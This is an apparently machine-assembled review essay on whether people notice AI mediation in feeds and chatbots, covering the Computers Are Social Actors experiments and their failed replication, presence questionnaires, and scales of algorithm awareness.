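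A ranked feed is harder to check than a spellchecker, which underlines the words it questions so that the user can look them up in a dictionary. The feed also has an owner whose goals may differ from the user's. A user might want to relax for ten minutes and then phone her sister, while the company makes money if she keeps watching. Their goals often coincide, since neither wants her to see dull videos. But when they diverge, the feed is still working as its owner intended, so no malfunction alerts her to the problem the way a loose hammerhead alerts a carpenter.

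Even so, defenders of unnoticed tools are right that thinking about the ranking at every video wouldn't help her much, because she can't see the videos it passed over. But their argument doesn't justify the company keeping the ranking closed to her at other times. It would help her to have something like the engine noise in Weiser and Brown's example, perhaps a note that a third of the evening's videos were about family breakups, and a way to inspect and change the ranking when she has time.

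### Present without passing for a person

A chatbot can't go unnoticed the way a hammer can, because its user is talking to it. Fried and Hill (2026), in *Designing for Being-With*, ask instead what kind of presence it should have. They worry most about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support and may mistake fluent replies for empathy or professional competence. They propose "bounded relational presence", in which a chatbot stays attentive and responsive without claiming to be a person, a therapist or a friend with obligations.

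When someone returns after a break, a chatbot should acknowledge the gap, restate its role and explain what it remembers and why. It should avoid phrases such as "I'm always here", even when the user is upset. Its designers should vary the speed of its replies, because people may read a very fast answer as a confident one. When it ends a conversation, it should state its limits and suggest where else to go, because an abrupt refusal can feel like abandonment.

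The main example in *Co-Disclosing the Computer* is a garden plan. A user sketches a pond, and the software animates ripples on it and displays a small note with a question about adding a water filter. The user can tap the note or ignore it. Like the spelling checker's underline, the note appears where the user has a decision to make. The paper argues that people should be able to trace and contest what the language model does as part of ordinary use.

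Fried and Hill's proposals would help users remember that a machine is answering, but a chatbot could follow all of them and still describe the woman's quarrel in a way that favors her. Slower replies might backfire, because a pause can make a chatbot seem to be thinking as a person would. Fried and Hill base their principles on years of designing and observing chatbots, and report no experiment on how users respond to those principles.

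## The case that noticing changes little

Fried and Hill want chatbots to keep reminding people what they are talking to. Other researchers would expect these reminders to change little, because people respond socially even to what they know is a machine. On this view, it is better to measure what users do than whether they have the AI in mind.

### ELIZA and the secretary

The evidence starts with ELIZA, often called the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and rearranged the pieces into a reply. "I am very unhappy these days" could become "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and the program would have handled any other words after "I am" the same way. If it found no keyword, it typed a stock remark or went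 back to something the user had said earlier.

ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. When a therapist says "Tell me about boats," patients assume he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum thought his users did the same for ELIZA, crediting it with knowledge and insight that would explain its replies.

Weizenbaum (1967) told a story in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* about his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his 1976 conclusion that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

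This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The secretary may not have wanted her boss to read what she was typing, just as she might not have wanted him to read her diary. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role whatever happened, so some of the involvement that startled him may have been acting.

### Politeness toward a computer

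In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested the idea in a research program called *Computers Are Social Actors*. They took a finding about how people treat each other and reran the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people.

One such finding is that people rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when someone else does. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes a test of whether people show a computer the same politeness. The 22 participants used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs. Each sat alone at a computer that showed only text and buttons. It taught them 20 facts about American life, tested them, told them which answers were right, and said it had done a great job. Half the participants then rated its performance on that same computer, and the other half answered identical questions on a different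 computer across the room.

The people who answered on the same computer rated it more favorably on 20 of 22 adjectives, including "competent" and "friendly". Their answers also varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite instead of frank. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) reports a version with 30 people, in which those who gave their ratings on paper were also less polite. The same pattern appeared when the computers had voices, but Reeves and Nass found that voices made people no more polite than text did.

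When the researchers revealed their prediction afterwards, every participant said confidently that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would. None had been thinking about the programmer either. Those who used two computers assumed one person had programmed both, so if they had been polite for the programmer's sake, switching computers should not have affected their answers.

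Reeves and Nass took the denials as a sign that the politeness was unconscious. That is plausible, but people might also deny being polite to a computer because it sounds silly, or because they don't remember what they were thinking. The denials are better evidence that asking people is a poor way to find out how they respond to machines. The participants knew they were rating a computer, but the experiment didn't measure whether they had this in mind while choosing their answers.

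### Acting without thinking about it

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained such results with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People act *mindlessly* when a few familiar cues set off a habit and they ignore signs that the habit doesn't fit. A computer that uses words and takes turns is enough like a person to set off habits such as politeness and returning favors. Nass and Moon rejected the idea that users sincerely believe computers have human qualities, because users say they don't believe this.

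Reeves and Nass traced the habit to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so people still treat whatever seems social as real unless they stop to think. Frightened filmgoers do this when they tell themselves it's only a movie. But it takes effort, tends to fail when people are tired or busy, and makes the plot hard to follow.

This concession means that knowing about a machine changes little, but keeping it in mind does change something, at least for as long as a person can manage it. The theory therefore supports the claim that noticing is tiring and doesn't last, which is narrower than the claim some people draw from it.

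Nass and Moon admitted that they couldn't say exactly when mindless behavior would occur. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, tried to fill this gap with a revised theory called *Media Are Social Actors*, which divides social cues into two kinds:

- **Primary cues** are each enough to make a technology seem like a social being. They include a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape.
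- **Secondary cues** are weaker, and none is enough alone. They include size, movement, a mechanical voice, and language.

Language is only a secondary cue because its effect depends on the wording. A water bottle labeled "drink me" probably seems more social than one labeled "drink it", and chatty language that uses "I" has more effect than formal language. Lombard and Xu expect many strong cues to produce mindless social responses. When cues are few or weak, people have to make more of a deliberate effort to treat an object as social, as drivers do when they name their cars.

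The politeness experiment fits this scheme badly. The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", so under the scheme any politeness toward it was probably deliberate, but the participants denied this. Lombard and Xu say that responsiveness, which they treat as a combination of cues, should be enough to trigger a social response. This would apply to both the old tutor and a text chatbot, but then the ranking of cues explains little in either case. They also say that treating machines differently from humans doesn't refute the theory, because people treat friends differently from strangers too. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

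### The experiment that didn't replicate

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts but tested 132 people, while the original had about ten in each group. In the original, people rated the computer 5.6 on average when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. In the new study, both averages were 5.7, and the ratings varied about as much in one group as in the other.

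Heyselaar thinks the effect wore off as computers became familiar. Participants in the original study used computers mostly for email and word processing, and one that praised itself must have been a novelty. But her result can't show that the effect wore off, because the original study was so small that it may have exaggerated the effect or found one by chance.

She also suggests that people today may assume all computers are connected, so that the first would receive whatever they typed into the second, and that they were therefore polite on both. Both of her averages are close to the polite group's in the original, which fits this explanation, although the samples are three decades apart and the match could easily be a coincidence. An encyclopedia article, *Computers are social actors*, describes a 2011 study by Hong and Sundar in which people using online services judged the service provider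 instead of the machine in front of them. If that is common, moving someone to another computer no longer gives them a neutral place to answer.

*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but a continuing one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. It doesn't settle why the effect disappeared in younger people, who are more used to computers and perhaps also more likely to assume that computers share data. The 43-to-51 band is oddly narrow, so that finding is worth checking in a new sample. Still, Reeves and Nass claimed that all people respond this way automatically, whatever their age or experience. That now looks wrong for politeness toward desktop computers.

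### Will chatbots become ordinary?

If familiarity is the explanation, people could stop treating chatbots socially too. Heyselaar suggests this may happen within a generation, and cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot "friend" for three weeks and found it less likable and less believable with each conversation. If people did stop, reminders would be unnecessary because there would be no social response left to correct.

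Unlike the 1990s tutor, a chatbot answers what a person has said, usually calls itself "I", and may remember last week's conversation. If people respond to these cues and not to novelty, they may keep responding long after chatbots have become ordinary. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which repeated a 2019 experiment, found that a human conversational style still increased a chatbot's social presence, though the effects were generally smaller. The response could be fading, but repeat studies often find smaller effects than the originals for statistical reasons.

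Nobody seems to have repeated the politeness experiment with a language model, but reviews still treat the old result as settled. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) says that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) starts its discussion of politeness from the same idea. Some of the newer research they discuss tests whether rude prompts make a model perform worse, which tells us about the model's training data but very little about its users.

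Older evidence also suggests that people's beliefs about their partner do matter. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants chat by text with a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that they were talking to a person next door. The experiment challenged the idea that people treat computers and humans alike. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or appease an interviewer they took to be human. A label can therefore make a difference to somebody who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, so the view that noticing changes little is more plausible for people who haven't made that mistake.

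### Dawkins and the nine-second pause

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins knew that Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot when he suggested in a spring 2026 opinion piece that it might be conscious. *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?* (Koplin and Moss, 2026) quotes him on what he does when he suspects that it isn't: "I do not tell her for fear of hurting her feelings". Koplin and Moss think he is wrong about Claude, but say that roughly one in three chatbot users have also suspected that a chatbot might be conscious.

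Dawkins is a poor example of mindlessness, though people often cite him as a modern version of Weizenbaum's secretary. He announced that he was being polite and gave a reason, whereas the participants in the politeness experiment denied being polite. He disagrees with most experts about what software could be, but he knows that Claude is software, so a notice reading "this is an AI" would only repeat what he already accepts. Koplin and Moss doubt that even a notice denying consciousness would do much, and would prefer chatbots that don't say "I" or look like messaging apps.

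*Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) discusses a more ordinary case, in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. They felt something they didn't believe, which is closer to what Nass and Moon had in mind.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 adults a chatbot to help with writing or advice, and made it wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before answering. The delay was unrelated to the question or the answer, yet people generally judged slower answers to be more thoughtful and useful. They rated answers most useful after the nine-second delay, according to NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better*.

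In *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) calls it unethical to add delays on purpose, as the researchers suggest for weightier questions. He concludes that people judge AI as they judge each other, and take a pause as a sign of thought. But the participants may have been thinking about software instead. AI companies now offer slower models that reason for longer, so "slower means better" is a reasonable guess about a chatbot. If so, paying more attention to the machine would have made the participants more likely to be misled by the delay.

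Timing can probably also work as a social cue. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 50 people and found that a conversational agent seemed more human when it varied its pauses to suit the conversation.

### Telling people what they already know

The view predicts that the label "You are talking to an AI" won't change how a chatbot influences people who already know they are talking to one. The woman who asks about her sister would read the label, agree with it, and give the chatbot's answer as much weight as before. The prediction doesn't cover a notice with information that is new to her, such as a warning that chatbots tend to take the user's side.

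Even this modest prediction goes beyond what the research on politeness shows. People give up nothing by rating a computer kindly, and someone who thanks a chatbot may still ignore its advice. The research applies even less to feeds, since hardly anyone feels a need to be polite to a ranking. Experiments on AI labels can test the prediction directly by measuring what people believe or choose after they read a label.

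If labels do fail, it may be because people keep the AI in mind and follow it anyway, in which case noticing is the wrong thing to measure. Or people may read the label and forget it a minute later. To tell these apart, an experiment would also need to remind people of the AI at the moment they decide, in a way they can't ignore.

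## What presence questionnaires measure when the medium is an AI

Testing these three views requires a way to tell when a person has stopped noticing an AI. Presence researchers have usually relied on questionnaires that people fill in afterwards. In a statement on measurement, the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR) explains that questionnaires are cheap and easy to use, and that their questions look like sensible things to ask about presence. Researchers wrote most of these questionnaires for virtual reality or film, and some researchers now use similar questions with chatbots. Very few of the questions are about whether people noticed the technology.

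### Questionnaires for headsets and screens

In *Measuring Presence in Virtual Environments* (1998), Witmer and Singer describe the Presence Questionnaire, which they developed at the US Army Research Institute for people using virtual reality. They defined presence as the experience of being in one place while physically in another. They began with 32 questions, mostly about things theorists expected to cause presence, such as control over events. In four experiments, 152 students did tasks such as steering through virtual doorways or learning a route through a virtual office building, then answered the questions on seven-point scales.

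Witmer and Singer kept the 19 questions whose answers were most strongly correlated. The largest group covers involvement and control, and includes "How much were you able to control events?" Smaller groups cover how natural the interaction felt and whether the equipment got in the way. A person's score is the sum of their answers, which averaged 98 out of a possible 133.

Mel Slater, Martin Usoh and Anthony Steed, computer scientists in London, wrote a much shorter questionnaire, which began with three questions and grew to six. The questions cover people's sense of being in the virtual place, whether it became "the reality" for a while, and whether they remember it as somewhere they visited or as images they saw. Answers again run from one to seven, but researchers often score them by counting the sixes and sevens, so someone who answers five every time gets zero.

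Lessiter, Freeman and colleagues (2001), in *A Cross-Media Presence Questionnaire*, wanted to compare different media, so they avoided questions about particular devices. They gave 63 statements to 604 people who had just seen an IMAX film, an ordinary film or a short video, or played a racing game. People marked how far they agreed, from one to five. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups statements by how closely the answers rise and fall together, and found four groups:

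- **Sense of Physical Space**, as in "I had a sense of being in the scenes displayed".
- **Engagement**, as in "I enjoyed myself".
- **Ecological Validity**, meaning realism, as in "The content seemed believable to me".
- **Negative Effects**, such as dizziness and eyestrain.

The finished version, the ITC-Sense of Presence Inventory, has 44 statements, and researchers work out a separate average for each group.

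The Temple Presence Inventory, which grew out of work that Lombard, Ditton and others presented in 2000, has the widest range. Its eight dimensions include spatial presence, engagement, two sorts of realism and several sorts of social presence. Respondents answer on seven-point scales, and researchers average the answers for each dimension. For "social richness", people place the experience between opposites such as "impersonal" and "personal". One spatial question is whether watching felt more like looking at a movie screen or through a window.

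Researchers are still writing new questionnaires for virtual reality. *The Fidelity-based Presence Scale (FPS)* (2025) has ten questions, developed with presence experts and tested on 55 people. It separates presence due to the interaction, the scenario and the display, so designers can see which part of a system needs work.

### Scales for the feeling of company

Someone typing to a chatbot doesn't feel transported anywhere, so chatbot researchers mostly use social presence scales, which also come from older media. The *Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory* measures the sense of being with another person and whether that sense is mutual. It pairs statements about what the respondent noticed or understood with matching ones about the partner. This follows Biocca and Harms's theory, as Lombard and colleagues summarize it, that people first detect that someone is there, then engage with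 them, and at the highest level are aware of each other's awareness. On a shorter scale from Stanford's virtual-reality laboratory (VHIL, 2022), people rate statements such as "It felt like I was face-to-face with others" from "not at all" to "extremely".

David Gefen and Detmar Straub, who studied email and online shopping, wrote five statements that are easier to adapt to a chatbot. People rate how much they agree that a website has a sense of human contact, personalness, sociability, human warmth and human sensitivity. Researchers replace "website" with "chatbot" and average the ratings.

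A shopper could agree with all five statements while fully aware that she was on a website. The scale measures whether a medium feels warm, which made sense for a shop that wanted customers to trust it. It was never meant to detect whether customers had forgotten they were using a website.

### What the items are about

Researchers call the questions and statements on a questionnaire *items*. The table groups some items by subject and shows what a chatbot or feed user could mean by agreeing with each one.

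| Subject | Example | What agreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "a sense of human warmth" (Gefen and Straub) | The chatbot's tone was kind |
| Being elsewhere | "It felt as if I was visiting another place" (VHIL) | Very little in a text chat |
| Absorption | "I enjoyed myself" (Lessiter and colleagues) | The videos were good |
| Realism | "The content seemed believable to me" (Lessiter and colleagues) | The advice sounded right |
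| Not registering the technology | "I found it easy to forget that I was watching a display" (Lessiter and colleagues) | The user wasn't thinking about the screen |

Only the last item comes close to asking whether a user stopped noticing, and Lessiter and colleagues deleted it. Their analysis gave each item a *loading* on each group, which is roughly its correlation with that group, and they dropped any item with no loading of at least 0.3. The loadings for this one were 0.19, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.19. Because the method kept the four groups statistically independent, squaring the loadings and adding them up gives the share of the variation in answers that the groups explain:

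0.19² + 0.23² + 0.25² + 0.19² ≈ 0.19

So physical space, engagement, realism and discomfort together explained about 19% of the differences in how easily people said they forgot the display.

Witmer and Singer also dropped the question "How aware were you of your display and control devices?" from their Presence Questionnaire, along with seven other items that made the questionnaire less consistent. They had included the question because other researchers argued that clumsy equipment reduces presence, but its correlation with the total score was −0.14, so the two had about 2% of their variation in common.

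Lombard and Ditton's definition of presence centers on failing to register the medium. If the questionnaires measured that, these two items should have been among the best. The results don't prove that forgetting the technology is unrelated to presence, because answers to a single question are noisy and people may have disagreed about what it means to "forget" a cinema screen.

The way researchers build questionnaires also tends to exclude questions about noticing the AI. They write many questions, keep those whose answers correlate, and discard the rest. If most of the questions are about enjoyment and realism, a question that measures noticing well will correlate poorly with them and be discarded.

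A few surviving items come near the subject. Witmer and Singer kept one about concentrating on the task "rather than on the mechanisms" used to perform it. In the igroup questionnaire, also common in virtual reality, people say whether they felt they were acting in the virtual space or "operating something from outside". The Temple question about the window and the London question about images also come close, but all four items are about equipment or pictures. The woman on Instagram can lose all awareness of her phone and still wonder why she got that video, or be irritated by a cracked screen and never think about the ranking.

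The igroup questionnaire also has an item on how aware people were of the real world around them, such as sounds and room temperature. This item measures whether they lost track of their surroundings, which can happen while they are still aware of the AI. For example, a passenger may miss her stop because she is arguing with a chatbot, and she may be arguing because she doesn't trust an AI on the subject.

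### The office that was real

If presence means that an experience seems unmediated, people in an ordinary room should get the highest possible score. Usoh and colleagues in London tested this in *Using Presence Questionnaires in Reality* (2000). Ten people searched a real office for a box, and ten others did the same in a virtual copy of it. Everyone then filled in the Presence Questionnaire and the researchers' own questionnaire, in random order.

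The two groups' average scores on the Presence Questionnaire did not differ significantly. On the London questions, the real office scored only marginally higher. Usoh and colleagues concluded that such questionnaires may be useful when everyone has had the same kind of experience, but doubted their usefulness for comparing different kinds.

With ten people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large difference, well over one standard deviation, so it can't show that the two offices produced equal scores. But the difference between a real room and the computer graphics of the late 1990s should have been that large. Most likely, people judged each office by what they expected of it. A headset user may call the interaction natural just because a drawer opens, which someone in a real office would take for granted.

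Lessiter and colleagues, who published a year later, thought presence was a more useful idea when researchers applied it only to media, because in the physical world people are always "there" and rarely think about it. On this view the test is unfair, because it is odd to ask how present someone felt in a real office, and odd answers don't discredit the questionnaire. That is reasonable, but they also wrote that real experience can serve as the benchmark against which people judge media, and it is of little use as a benchmark if people can't be scored on it.

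The same score can mean different things in different settings. If clients rate a human counselor 5 out of 7 for warmth and other people rate a chatbot 5, the chatbot hasn't necessarily matched the counselor, because its users may have rated it as warm for a machine. It is safer to compare scores between two versions of the same chatbot.

### How colorful was yesterday?

Slater later made a more basic objection in *How Colorful Was Your Day?* (2004). He invented a mental quality, "the colorfulness of the experience", and asked 74 people about it online, and they answered readily. People who reported a more colorful day had also got more of their tasks done, and were more likely to call the day good and pleasant and less likely to call it frustrating.

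Slater argued that those results are meaningless, even though a researcher could publish them as the first findings about colorfulness. He had no reason to think that anyone had been experiencing a degree of colorfulness before he asked. The answers still varied between people and correlated sensibly with other answers, and presence researchers were offering much the same as evidence that presence exists. *Never The Same* (Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues, 2024) quotes his worry that presence may seem to exist "simply because questions are asked about it".

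Defenders of questionnaires had been working on parts of this problem before Slater's paper. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer whom Witmer and Singer cite, argued in 1992 that presence is a subjective sensation, so people's own reports have to be the basic measurement. ISPR admits in its statement that introspection can change the answer, and that people may guess what a researcher hopes to hear and answer accordingly. It suggests that researchers design questionnaires more carefully and use the same questions as each other. Lessiter and colleagues never used the word "presence" in their items, because most people don't know what researchers mean by it.

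Lessiter and colleagues also reported an awkward finding from their own research group. Before rating their presence in a test film, some viewers practiced by rating how interesting another film was, and others by rating how three-dimensional it looked. Those who had practiced on interest gave presence ratings that were less sensitive to whether the test film was in 3-D. The practice question had changed what "presence" meant to them. Lessiter and colleagues took this as a reason to ask many questions about several dimensions. But Slater would expect the same finding, and asking more questions doesn't obviously solve the problem, since he could easily have written 44 questions about colorfulness.

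A better defense is that the answers depend on what people saw. Average scores for Sense of Physical Space were highest after 3-D IMAX films and lowest after short videos on a 28-inch television, and each person had rated only one of them. The films also differed, so the screen may not explain the whole difference, but people were clearly not answering at random. Still, ratings of colorfulness would probably also be higher in an IMAX cinema. To show that a questionnaire measures noticing, researchers would have to change how much people notice the technology while keeping the picture and story the same, and check whether the scores change.

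There is also evidence against the defenders' critics on a narrower complaint, that people have to take off the headset before they can answer. In *Using Presence Questionnaires*, Schwind, Knierim and colleagues (2019) had 36 people fill in three questionnaires either inside or outside virtual reality. The average scores did not differ between the two settings, but the spread of the answers did.

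Slater argued against relying on questionnaires alone, and *A Separate Reality*, a 2022 review he co-wrote, still covers them alongside physiological and behavioral measures and breaks in presence. *How we experience immersive virtual environments* (2009) instead starts by treating presence as the way people respond to their surroundings. In that account, presence arises when computer-generated sensory data successfully replace real sensory data. This works well for a headset, but a text chatbot replaces no sensory data, so anyone who wants to study one this way has to decide what response would show that the user had stopped noticing the AI's influence.

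Researchers often modify the presence questionnaires they use. Kukshinov and colleagues took a random sample of 100 studies that used one of three well-known presence scales. In 67 of them, the researchers had modified the scale, mostly by cutting questions, and in 22 of those they had reworded some. The researchers checked that the modified version was still valid in only four studies. Nearly all the studies were about virtual or augmented reality. The scales were written for those media, so chatbot researchers have to change more.

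### Two chatbot studies

*Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (Yang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) tested a group chat for construction workers under stress. Three AI characters answered the user: a safety specialist, a human-resources adviser and a fellow worker. Twelve people each played a role, such as a carpenter with an injured shoulder, and used both the group chat and a single ordinary chatbot running on the same language model.

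After each conversation, participants answered three questions about whether the AI felt human-like, whether they trusted its answers to be practical, and whether they would use it in future. The paper treats these as one scale of "Perceived Social Presence and Trust" and reports a 60% improvement for the group chat. The average on the human-like question rose from 1.42 to 3.33.

The argument for combining the three questions is that people answered them consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of such consistency, was 0.91 for the group chat, and the paper takes this to mean that the questions measure one underlying thing. But people who like a product tend to rate everything about it highly, and twelve people are too few to separate presence from general approval. Someone who got a useful answer about safety equipment and wanted to come back would raise the combined score even if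 they never felt they had company.

None of this required participants to forget about the AI. Before they began, the researchers had briefed them on how the system worked and what role each AI character had. One participant liked that "each chat bots had their own personality and background" and said this made the chatbots feel "more real and human". Evidently this person could find something human while still calling it a chatbot. The participant may have forgotten about the AI for a few minutes during the conversation, but the rating would be as high either way.

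*Relational intelligence in AI chatbots* treats social presence as a matter of warmth and empathy. Its sample is much larger, with 690 Chinese tourists who regularly used AI chatbots to plan trips. Tourists who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more engaged, and this link was stronger among those who perceived more social presence.

The link between warmth and engagement may be useful to a travel company, but it could be the same whether or not the tourists kept the AI in mind. Only people who used AI chatbots could take part, so all of them knew what they were rating, and a tourist can find a chatbot considerate while remembering throughout that it is software.

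### Equal scores, opposite awareness

A social presence score can be badly misleading. Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister has a brother, and he asks the same chatbot about the quarrel. Afterwards, both rate the chatbot from one to seven on each of Gefen and Straub's five items.

| Item | The woman | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact | 4 | 6 |
| Personalness | 6 | 5 |
| Sociability | 5 | 5 |
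| Human warmth | 6 | 4 |
| Human sensitivity | 4 | 5 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **5.0** |
| Thought about software having worded the answer | Throughout | Not once |

Two people can get the same average score on a presence questionnaire when only one of them has stopped noticing the AI, so a researcher can't use the average to tell them apart. For example, a woman might find a chatbot kind but remember in every paragraph that a program wrote it, and twice ask it for her sister's side of a quarrel. Her brother might find it good company and read its account of the quarrel as a plain statement of what happened.

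Low scores can also be misleading. The brother might next ask for a summary of his rights as a tenant and rate the chatbot one on every item because a list of rules isn't warm. He could still forget that software had decided which rules to include. Anyone worried about misplaced trust would want to identify him, but a social presence scale would rank him last.

Across many users, the scores might still provide some information about noticing. If people who keep the AI in mind usually find it a little colder, those who don't will rate it slightly warmer on average. But a study would have to measure noticing separately to establish that link, and a weak link couldn't identify which users had stopped noticing.

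### The missing question

None of these instruments includes an item on whether chatbot users stopped noticing that a system had selected or worded the information. Scales of algorithm awareness come closer, but they measure what people know about such systems, not whether they have that knowledge in mind.

A candidate item would be easy to write, such as "While I was reading the answer, I thought about the software having chosen what to include." A version for feeds could refer to the ranking. Showing that the item works would be harder. Agreement should rise when researchers make the software's role more obvious, and stay about the same when they only make the chatbot friendlier. Researchers would also need to keep the item even if its answers didn't correlate with answers about warmth and enjoyment, the point at which earlier questionnaires lost their comparable items.

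Relying on memory is also a problem, because people who never thought about the AI have no particular moment to recall. Being asked also suggests to them that perhaps they should have thought about it. Some will answer "of course I knew it was an AI", which is true but doesn't show whether they were thinking about it at the time.

Asking users during the conversation would rely less on their memory. ISPR's statement describes studies in which people turned a dial while watching, or called out whenever they switched between feeling that they were in the virtual world and in the real one. A chatbot user could likewise report whenever the software came to mind. But having to report this would probably keep users from forgetting the AI for long.

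## Surveys of whether people know an algorithm selects their feed

Researchers who study recommendation feeds have mostly examined whether people know that software chooses what they see, rather than presence. They call this knowledge *algorithm awareness*, and it is easier to measure than noticing.

### The posts Facebook left out

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The interviewers asked whether a story would appear in the participant's News Feed if a friend made it visible to all her friends. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought their feed showed everything their friends posted. These participants assumed that if they missed something, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

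The researchers then used FeedVis, a program they had built, to show participants what Facebook had left out. One column held every story that a participant's friends had posted over a week or less. The column beside it held only the stories in the participant's feed, so the hidden ones showed up as gaps. Another screen grouped friends by whether almost none, about half, or nearly all of their stories appeared in the feed.

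Fifteen of the 25 were very surprised at how much was missing from their feeds, and one compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Seven had assumed from the gaps that certain friends didn't post. The woman quoted in the paper's title had never seen a friend's posts and had taken this to mean they weren't close. She later quit Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

Most people calmed down, and more than half came to appreciate the filtering. When they could rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different group but only 17% of the stories. Of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 had started trying to influence it, for example by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they "liked".

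The famous 62.5% figure is a poor estimate of how many Facebook users were unaware of the filtering in 2015, because the sample had only 40 people and wasn't random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In the sample, everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew about the filtering, as did all seven people who ran a page or group, where Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Most of those who knew had worked it out by seeing that some friends turned up far more often than others. Apparently people could look at a filtered feed for years without learning that it was filtered, unless they had something to compare it with.

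### Three ways to score awareness

Interviews like these take hours, so researchers have since written questionnaires. Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese (2021), in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?*, introduced the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. It has 13 statements in four groups:

- **Content filtering:** algorithms recommend, prioritize and tailor content, and show other people something different.
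- **Automated decision-making:** algorithms choose the content without needing human judgment.
- **Human-algorithm interplay:** the recommendations depend on what the user does online.
- **Ethical considerations:** the recommendations can carry human prejudices and stereotypes, among other problems.

People rate each statement from 1, "not at all aware", to 5, "completely aware". In *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness (AMCA) Scale*, Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024) gave a translation to 414 students at one Turkish university and found the same four groups of statements. Their answers were highly consistent across statements, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90.

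Consistent answers don't show that the students knew any of this beforehand. The scale presents every statement as a fact, so a person can learn that algorithms tailor content while rating their awareness of it. Anyone who answers 5 to every statement gets a perfect score. The statement about human judgment is also debatable, since people at the company decide what the software should predict, and a well-informed user might hesitate over it and lose points.

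The questions in the *algorithm literacy scale* have right and wrong answers, though people can also answer "I don't know". Its developers tested 46 questions on 331 German internet users in July 2019 and a shorter set on 1,041 more that October, and kept 22. Eleven test awareness of where algorithms are used. Early drafts included decoys such as printed newspapers. The other 11 test knowledge of how algorithms work and what they can lead to.

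The developers scored the answers using *item response theory*, which estimates how hard each question is as well as how much each person knows. They chose its simplest version, the Rasch model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, θ is the person's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance. The chance rises to about 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to about 88% if it does so by two. A question that nearly everyone gets right does little to separate people by ability, so the developers dropped one after 97% of the first group correctly said that algorithms don't use our dreams as data. The model also lets researchers replace questions that become outdated as the technology changes every year, and still compare new scores with old ones.

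On average, the 1,041 Germans got 6.2 of the 11 awareness questions and 5.1 of the 11 knowledge questions right. Random guessing on 11 true-or-false questions would average 5.5. But people who say they don't know get no points, so a low score can partly reflect honesty. The test does seem to measure something practical, since people with higher scores were better at predicting which video YouTube would play next and at telling an online shopper how to get rid of ads for trekking gear.

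The third instrument, the Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale, comes from research on automation, where operators can lose track of what a machine is doing. *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) describes its six items. Two cover whether users can see what information the system collects, two whether they understand what it does with that information, and two whether they can predict the result. People rate each item from 1 to 6, and researchers average the ratings. The average was 4.24 among 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app, and 3.34 among 230 Spotify users who had just used the service to build a station around a song they chose.

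This scale fits a chatbot or a feed equally well because its items refer only to "the system". But it measures how well people feel they understand a system, as its developers acknowledge.

### What surveys have found

Results vary a great deal with the question. In a Norwegian survey by Gran, Booth and Bucher, 41% of people reported no awareness of algorithms and another 21% reported low awareness, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The University of Bristol reported in 2020 that most of 1,065 Germans surveyed knew that AI was used on the internet. Norwegians are unlikely to have known so much less than Germans, so the gap probably arises because it is easier to recognize that AI is used somewhere online than to call oneself aware of algorithms.

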